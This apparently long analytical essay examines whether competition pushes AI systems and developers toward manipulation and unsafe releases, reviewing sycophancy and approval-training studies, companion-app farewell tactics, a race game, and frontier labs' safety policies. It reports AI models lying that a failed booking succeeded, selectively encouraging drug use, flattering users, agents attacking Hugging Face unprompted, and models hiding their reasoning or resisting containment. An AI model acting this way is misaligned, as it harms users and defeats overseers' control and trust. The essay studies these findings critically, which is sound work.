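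Of the garages with no close rival, 10.9% were in the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of those with at least one. Leniency might have spread because strict garages closed, copied their neighbours or relaxed their standards after losing customers, and any of the three would produce these figures. Failure could have removed many strict garages, since a fifth of all garages stopped testing during the four years, most of them within two years of opening.

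The evidence is better on how leniency persists once a garage has adopted it. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research by Pierce and Snyder, which found that when inspectors changed jobs, their pass rates moved towards those of their new garage. This is much as Nelson and Winter's account of routines would predict. A strict inspector who joins a lenient garage is therefore likely to become more lenient.

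## Does training AI to win approval make it deceive?

Language models are easier to experiment on than New York's garages, whose history nobody can rerun without rivals. Researchers can copy a model, train the copy to please an audience, and compare it with the original. Such training is a form of selection, with the audience's approval as the payoff.

The results bear on three claims that people often conflate, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The claims are that training AI to win approval rewards manipulation, that manipulation earns a company more money, and that the company's competitors then copy it.

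### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small, publicly downloadable AI models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to sell products, win votes and collect likes.

For the sales task, a model read the description of a real Amazon product and wrote two sales pitches, with instructions to stay true to the description. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 shoppers with different biographies, some taken from films (one shopper was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*). Each shopper commented on the two pitches and chose one. El and Zou kept the pitch that most shoppers chose. They used 1,024 products for training. The election task used biographies of candidates for Congress, and the social media task used news articles.

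They tried two training methods. The simpler one makes the model more likely to write the winning pitches. The other, which they call text feedback, also trains it to predict the shoppers' comments, so that it can learn what they liked. Training reduces a number called the loss:

loss = −log P(winning pitch) − Σ log P(shopper's comment)

P is the probability the model gives to a text, and the sum covers all 20 shoppers. The simpler method uses only the first term.

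The trained models then competed with their untrained versions on new products, candidates and articles. The models trained with text feedback won between 50.5% and 57.5% of the simulated choices. El and Zou also had GPT-4o check every text for several kinds of misconduct. The table shows the share it flagged before and after text feedback.

| Flagged texts | Qwen | Relative change | Llama | Relative change |
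|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | +40% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14% |
| Populist campaign speeches | 26.69% → 29.87% | +12% | 23.02% → 24.97% | +8% |
| Campaign speeches with invented figures | 5.70% → 7.23% | +27% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| Posts that encourage unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% | +16% | 0.98% → 1.37% | +40% |
| Posts with invented figures | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% |

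The relative changes sound much larger than the absolute ones. Llama's 14% rise in misleading pitches was an increase from about 23 to 27 in 1,024. The paper's abstract pairs that rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the gain came from the simpler training method, which raised misleading pitches by only 5.7%.

Some of the checks are also crude. El and Zou's check for disinformation flags any figure that doesn't appear in the source, such as a post's death toll of 80 for a bombing when the article said at least 78. It would miss a lie that contained no number. The check for populism looks for phrases such as "take back", which may be unpleasant but needn't deceive anyone.

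### Why the trained models won

After text feedback, Llama's sales pitches won about 55.9% of contests, 5.9 points more than half, while the share of its pitches that were misleading rose by 0.3 points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, that would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too mild for the check to flag. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by 40%, although it sold hardly any more than before.

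Selecting the winning posts can't fully explain the largest increase either. When a model writes two posts and the researchers keep one, the share with invented figures can at most double, even if such posts always win. Qwen's share nearly tripled, so the training must have changed the model in some other way too, perhaps by making its posts more specific.

*The Moltbook Files* (2026) gives a reason to suspect that training itself makes models less truthful. Models became less truthful after training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but the drop was about as large after training on ordinary Reddit posts. El and Zou compared trained models only with untrained ones. Comparing them with models trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change was due to the audience's approval.

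El and Zou repeated the experiment with shoppers, voters and readers described only by age, sex, income and a few similar traits. The trained models again beat the untrained ones, but their conduct worsened less consistently. Across both models, both training methods and all five checks, bad conduct increased in 13 of 20 comparisons, down from 18 of 20 with the first audience. Misleading pitches and populist language increased in every comparison.

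El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on 38 real people, who compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. Training on simulated shoppers can make a pitch more attractive to real ones. The result doesn't show that deception helped, because at the rate in the table only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading. It is also less certain than the paper's statistics imply, since they treat the 925 choices as independent when each person made about 24 of them.

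The competition in this experiment was brief, and during training each draft competed only with another draft by the same model. No shopper received the product, returned it or warned a friend, and no seller saw what a rival had written. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can check facts elsewhere, might punish made-up claims that simulated users accept.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call such behaviour sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of what went wrong.

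OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers and making highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on whether users gave ChatGPT's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In an early assessment, OpenAI said this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

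OpenAI's standard tests before the release looked good, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem, and the next day it began restoring the old version. It promised to test for flattery and to let behavioural problems block a release even when users' ratings were good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

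This case involved real users and a real product, so it is stronger evidence than a simulation would be that training for approval can reward flattery. But it is a poor experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and could say only that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had likely made the problem worse. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other things, when it noticed the problem. People's reactions in the first days after release were evidently more informative than those of the small group in the trial.

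### Users who are easy to please

A good average rating can hide harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this before the GPT-4o episode in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed, but users couldn't see the failure. They gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped lying and learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

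In another setting, people asked for help with temptations such as drug use, and only 2% of them would reward the model for encouraging the habit. Encouraging everybody would have lost it the approval of the other 98%, so the model learned to identify the 2% from how they described themselves and encouraged only them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change.

The simulated users' descriptions often made it obvious who was gullible, although Williams and colleagues got similar results with less explicit clues. The model was also very small by today's standards. The experiment shows that training on feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens with real users.

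### What real people approve of

People tend to like flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments, 1,604 participants received either flattering or more critical advice about a personal conflict. The flattering advice left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated it about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same model again.

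In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. Asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity. In a separate three-week study, people who used a flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life interactions by the end than users of a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

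*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in users' ratings of everyday conversations with Claude. The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

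Once harm had occurred, ratings depended on the type of harm. Users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave more approval than average. Users who had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had written and regretting it, gave much less. People can give a lower rating when they notice a harm, but a false belief feels true to the person who holds it. These figures come only from users who chose to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

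Flattery doesn't always mislead. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) asked 1,500 people to make choices in areas such as investing, charity and public policy, and to say beforehand which way they were leaning. About 62% of the chatbot's arguments favoured the person's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings made more similar choices after talking to it than people who had no chatbot, probably because it also supplied useful facts and users allowed for its bias. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite.

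There is good evidence that approval rewards manipulation in the form of flattery, which people like even when it worsens their judgement of a quarrel. The evidence that it rewards outright lies comes mostly from simulated users.

### From approval to profit

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, earn money from subscriptions, extras and advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six of these apps do when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted briefly and then said it was leaving.

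| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Some replies made the user feel guilty about leaving so soon, and others hinted at a secret or described grabbing the user by the arm. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, sold no premium extras at the time. The audit can't show whether the other companies designed these replies, trained their models to prolong conversations, or let the models imitate clingy characters from fiction.

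The replies keep people chatting, at least for a few minutes. In an experiment with 1,161 people, those who got a polite goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those told that the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent about 15 times as many messages. They stayed out of curiosity and did not enjoy the conversation more. Other tactics made people angry, and some of the extra messages were complaints.

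A company would also want to know whether manipulated users come back. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people a single farewell and asked how likely they would be to stop using such an app. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 46 after a neutral reply and 74 after a reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. After the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, the average was 43, no worse than after the neutral reply. That hint was the most effective tactic, and it did no detectable harm to the company's reputation. Under Klein and Leffler's theory, a seller has no reason to avoid a trick that customers don't resent.

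None of this measures profit. Extra minutes may bring in advertising money, but they can also raise a company's computing costs without adding subscriptions. Only 12% to 23% of conversations included a goodbye in the three sets that De Freitas and colleagues examined. Even their question about leaving the app measured only what people expected to do after one imaginary exchange.

Conlon and Schwardmann found evidence that more flattery doesn't always make a general chatbot sell better. They instructed one version of their chatbot to flatter more, which raised the share of arguments on the user's side from 62% to 77%. Users found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and they seemed slightly less willing to use it again. This is compatible with the preference for flattery in the other studies, which compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral or critical one. People may like some flattery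 but find more of it tiresome. If so, profit would stop pushing companies to add flattery at some point, though the amount reached by then could still be harmful.

### Have competitors copied it?

The evidence that competitors copy manipulation is the weakest. The companion apps differed widely in how often they used it, which would be unlikely if they had all copied the most manipulative app. But a single audit can't show whether the others are becoming more like it. Researchers would have to repeat the audit over several years to see whether one app's tactics later appear in its rivals.

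*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) comes closer to observing rivals together. It examined 2,583 emails between AI sellers that competed over a long period, and classified 12.6% of them as misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims. Sellers were more likely to send a misaligned email after receiving one, which could be imitation or retaliation. Misaligned emails became less common over time, whereas successful copying should have made them more common. The study did not train the sellers to win customers, so it neither confirms nor refutes El and Zou's result.

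General chatbots all flatter their users, but the flattery doesn't seem to be growing. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models did this somewhat less than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. If the companies were still trying to outdo each other in flattery, the newer models should flatter more.

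Copying could have happened before 2024 and stopped when the companies reached the level of agreement users like best. They could also have reached that level separately, because many of them train their models on people's ratings. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) describes how AI could become agreeable without being rewarded for agreement. In its theoretical model, users check an answer less carefully when it confirms what they already thought. A company that wants to protect its reputation then has a reason to make its AI agree with users, because they are less likely to catch mistakes that match their beliefs.

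## Do rivals make AI developers cut safety work?

Outsiders can rarely see which safety tests an AI company skipped, let alone why, so Fernández Domingos and Han used a game to study the decision to skip safety work. They recruited people online and paired them, with each person playing a company racing to develop a technology. The companies' speeds and sales figures came from the race model in which skipping safety work spreads by imitation.

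In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe one took the player 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner who had made unsafe moves could lose everything. The chance of this was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, so with a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

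The main analysis covers 338 participants, who faced maximum risks of 10%, 60% or 90%. The data supported neither prediction the researchers had made before collecting it: that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that those who liked gambling would make more unsafe moves.

The game's rules may help explain the first result. In nine rounds, a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that move carries a risk of only 10%. A player who makes it earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout, so a high maximum risk gives little reason to avoid unsafe moves altogether.

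Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after participants behaved differently than the model predicted. People in this group seem to have played unsafe more often than the others. The paper's regressions suggest this, although one of its captions states the opposite.

### Reacting to a rival

The paper's main findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned, which makes a chance result more likely. If a player had just played safe and was in an average position, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have played unsafe 60% of the time would then do so 73% of the time. In the planned analysis, the move multiplied the odds by only 1.3, which would take the same player to about 67%, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. That analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others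 throughout the game, which may explain part of the difference.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers did not account for how each player had begun the game. The estimated effect almost disappeared if only the rival had just played unsafe, and it reversed if the player had. The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, therefore overstates the evidence.

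Every participant had a rival, so nobody knows how they would have played alone. Unsafe moves also earned more in every round, which could tempt even a player who didn't care about winning. A group playing for similar rewards without an opponent could have separated the desire to win from the desire to earn more.

The players could also see each other's last move, whereas real developers see little of each other's testing. The experiment is therefore most relevant to conduct that rivals can observe, and published safety frameworks are a good place to look for such conduct.

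### A promise and its copies

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model gained certain dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon. If the company couldn't do so in time, it would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

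Eleven other companies have followed with similar frameworks, by Williams and Freund's count in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months, according to Anthropic's (2026) post explaining its latest rewrite. California, New York and the European Union have since made some form of framework compulsory.

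This is the best example so far of the "race to the top" that Amodei describes, because rivals adopted a practice that restrained them. But Anthropic's example was only one influence. Governments were also asking for such policies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them.

### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's promise always had an exception for rivals' conduct, which Williams and Freund found in a footnote. The company broadened the exception in the second version. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

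| Policy | What a rival has to do | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Develop AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Reach a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while urging the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements |

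Before using its clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival in question, which is a modest standard because that rival may be the least careful developer. OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause in one respect, because it applies only if the rival has released something.

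The clauses show that both companies had considered lowering their safeguards because of a rival, but they are not evidence that either had done so. A developer might also have a good reason to write such a clause, since keeping a safeguard does little to protect the public if a rival's equally dangerous model is available without it.

### The pause promise disappears

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which no longer promises a pause whenever safeguards fall short. The company committed to maintaining its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

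Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires a delay in only two situations, both involving a model that could greatly speed up research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is under control, and it must wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

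Anthropic's old policy let it relax its safeguards only if it had evidence of a careless rival. The new one requires it to delay only if it has evidence that all its rivals are careful or far behind. When evidence about rivals is missing, as it often will be, the company is now free to continue, whereas before it had to follow the strict rule.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". By its own account, the company rewrote its promise because of a race it expected to face, before any careless rival had put it in that position.

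### Three more reasons

Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

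If Anthropic had no rivals, security against a powerful state would be just as difficult, but the company could keep its promise by waiting until it had the safeguards. It would lose some income but not its place in the field. It could also wait for the laboratory trials to finish before training the next model. Rivals therefore made waiting, the obvious response to both problems, much more damaging to the company, though they didn't create the problems. The political reason also depends partly on rivalry, because governments that fear losing a race with other countries are less willing to impose rules.

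The timing suggests that the effort of complying and uncertainty about model capabilities also mattered. If a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, version 2.2 required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later. A company may want to drop a rule that is about to become demanding even if it has no competitors. But Anthropic wasn't simply avoiding the work, because it had already published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage without waiting for the model to reach the threshold.

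Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They prefer an honest policy to a strict one the company would not follow, and they value the new risk reports. Their main reservation about the reports is that Anthropic still largely judges itself.

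They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict promise can therefore make a developer's public statements about risk less reliable, especially when test results are open to dispute.

### What happened after version 3.0

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April it clarified that it could pause even when the policy didn't require it, and let the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, says that the company would also "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This is stronger than version 3.0 but much weaker than the old promise. Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who must receive an unredacted risk report,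 from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. Anthropic says this is to protect sensitive information as the company grows.

Anthropic has also met some of its nonbinding goals. It aimed to build an automated system by January 2027 that could find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished in October 2026. So a company under competitive pressure may still do safety work that nobody can force it to do.

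The policy's most important threshold now concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

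Outside experts with no interest in winning the race can disagree with such judgements. The evaluation organisation METR had access to unpublished data about Anthropic's models of July 2026. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that these models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold. If informed people can read the same evidence differently, a developer's lenient reading doesn't prove that it was in a hurry. But a developer that is in a hurry can use that uncertainty to justify a lenient reading.

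### Short tests and late reports

Journalists have reported several cases in which testing was short or its results came late. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. Some safety staff felt pressured to rush. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch was stressful for its teams.

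In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said automation had made its tests faster. Both explanations could be true. The shorter schedule alone doesn't show that OpenAI cut safety work, because a program may run in an afternoon what used to take a team a month. It would help to know whether the testers dropped any tests or left dangerous abilities unexplored.

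Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety documentation about three weeks later. The company had called the release experimental and said it had tested the model beforehand. A late report makes it harder for outsiders to object in time, but it doesn't show that the tests were late.

Anthropic has also admitted lapses. In 2024 it finished one round of evaluations three days after its policy's deadline, and some of the tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, so they might have underestimated it. The company said that the delay had allowed better testing and that the risk was minimal. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The missing techniques were more worrying than the missed deadline, which was a sign of extra care. Anthropic didn't attribute either lapse to a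 rival.

The two OpenAI cases are the most likely of these to involve rivalry, because insiders described pressure to release at the time. But companies also set launch dates to get products finished, even when they have no close competitors.

### What employees fear

The newest testimony comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), for which Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden or misrepresented their reasoning.

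Employees who knew what a release could lead to feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us".

This many sources deserve attention, although they are anonymous and Mills doesn't say how many employees share their view. They mostly describe a decision they fear the companies will make. So far the companies have held the models back, which is the opposite of premature deployment. The fear that companies will put profits before safety is also broader than a fear of competition, since a company without rivals could do the same. It might even find this easier, because its customers would have nowhere else to go.

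Keeping a model internal doesn't end a race either. A developer can use the model to write code and run experiments, and so build the next one sooner. Outsiders who watch only release dates would miss this competition. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged part of this problem by telling Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

Investors may be more patient than employees fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when the company announced in late November that it was delaying the training of its next model. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, and the price may have moved for other reasons.

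### What experts think

Many experts consider competition among AI developers and states one of the most serious dangers of AI. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey ran over three rounds, and the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. Competition tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest expected severity if organisations and governments carried on as usual, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

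The experts were more hopeful about practical countermeasures. With these in place, they gave only five risks a chance of catastrophe above 10%, and competition was not among them. They put all 24 risks above 5%, so the chance for competition must have fallen to between 5% and 10%.

The survey can't show whether rivalry changes what developers do, because the experts were given a description of the risk in which a race already makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. They were judging how bad the consequences would be. The survey also isn't fully independent of the arguments it might support, since Han, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Trout are among the paper's many contributors, many of whom also sat on the panel.

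### What would show that a rival was the cause

The most direct evidence would come from records made before a decision, such as a message moving a launch forward because a competitor had announced one. Companies seldom publish these, and even internal records can fail to show whether competition caused the decision, as in Boeing's case. A company's later explanations are less useful, because it can conveniently excuse cuts to safety work by blaming rivals or defend them by saying its tests are now faster.

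Comparing how much a developer shortens testing on different products could help show whether competition is the cause. Suppose a developer plans to test a coding assistant and a transcription tool for 40 days each, but a rival unexpectedly releases a better coding assistant. The developer then tests its own assistant for 25 days and the transcription tool for 34. Faster methods might explain the six days saved on both products, but they wouldn't easily explain the other nine saved on the assistant. One case would prove little, since the assistant might have been easier to test than expected. If the same pattern appeared after many surprise releases, mainly among the rival's closest competitors, it would be good evidence that rivalry shortens testing. Researchers can't look for this pattern yet because developers don't regularly publish how long they tested each model and which tests they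 left out.

Anthropic's policy could provide another kind of test. The company has promised that if it has strong evidence that all competitors at its level have brought catastrophic risk under control, it will match their safeguards and delay until it does. If it gets that evidence and delays, its claim that rivals kept it from doing more on safety will be more believable. If it finds a new reason to go ahead, cost or a lower estimate of the danger would be a better explanation than competition for its earlier decisions too.

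## Can AI companies slow down together? The attempt of 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement about the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Companies under that pressure should welcome a chance to slow down together, and over the next five months their leaders often discussed doing so.

An accident that July had made the subject urgent. Without being told to, a group of AI agents in a test of OpenAI's models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

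### OpenAI stops first

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

Liu (刘, 2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, written for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Some of this work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, and that the pause would affect later ones.

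OpenAI also built a monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company estimated that monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A rival that doesn't monitor its models avoids that expense.

The pause counts against the most pessimistic view, because OpenAI was poorly placed to pause. Its revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and investors were disappointed that it lagged behind Anthropic. However, its own agents had just attacked another company. An airline may ground its planes after a crash even while its competitors keep flying, so the pause is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would have stopped without an accident.

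Outsiders also couldn't check OpenAI's reason for pausing. Some of the users Liu quotes pointed out that a company could cite safety when it stops a training run that is going badly. A shortage of computing power is another possible motive. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much computing power. The shortage would have reduced what OpenAI gave up by pausing, because it could use the training chips to serve customers, but nothing shows that this was its reason.

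### Four leaders agree

In September 2026, Altman told his staff he was open to a safety pause coordinated with rival companies. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing the whole industry.

In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now argued that researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the internet.

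His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three other leaders responded the same day. The table separates their statements from their binding commitments.

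| Leader | Response to slower development | Firm commitment that weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed it | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic, whatever rivals do |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "we need to pace the frontier" | No stock-market listing in 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "the direction is correct", with details to work out | None |

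Nobody had promised to slow down. Amodei's only firm commitment was to let in evaluators, who could check whether companies had slowed down but would not make them do so. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

If the four leaders were in a stag hunt, their statements can still be enough to bring about a slowdown, because they should have made each leader more confident that the others would slow down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a developer has good reason to praise restraint and hope that its rivals practise it.

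Berkowitz suggests a less flattering motive, which was to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act against AI, and publicly putting safety first might have been the industry's only way to prevent one. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

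### Washington and Beijing

Amodei's second step depended on government support, but the president didn't want a slower industry. Trump told reporters later that month that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). He said people wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China.

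His administration was more willing to have the industry inspected. According to Amodei, a White House accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and the government set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures could make a later agreement easier to verify, but they don't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Amodei made an argument similar to Trump's about China in his own essay. He wrote that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. In November he put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American developers repeated a six-week delay while Chinese ones kept up their pace, that lead would be gone after four to eight delays.

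This calculation assumes that slowing the American industry wouldn't also slow Chinese companies. If those companies depend partly on copying American models, they would have less to copy. The calculation also assumes that the lead is worth keeping at any level of risk, which is where Amodei and supporters of a full pause disagree.

### Shareholders

A planned stock-market listing gives a developer a reason to keep growing fast until investors have bought their shares. Altman seemed to accept this when he postponed OpenAI's listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November.

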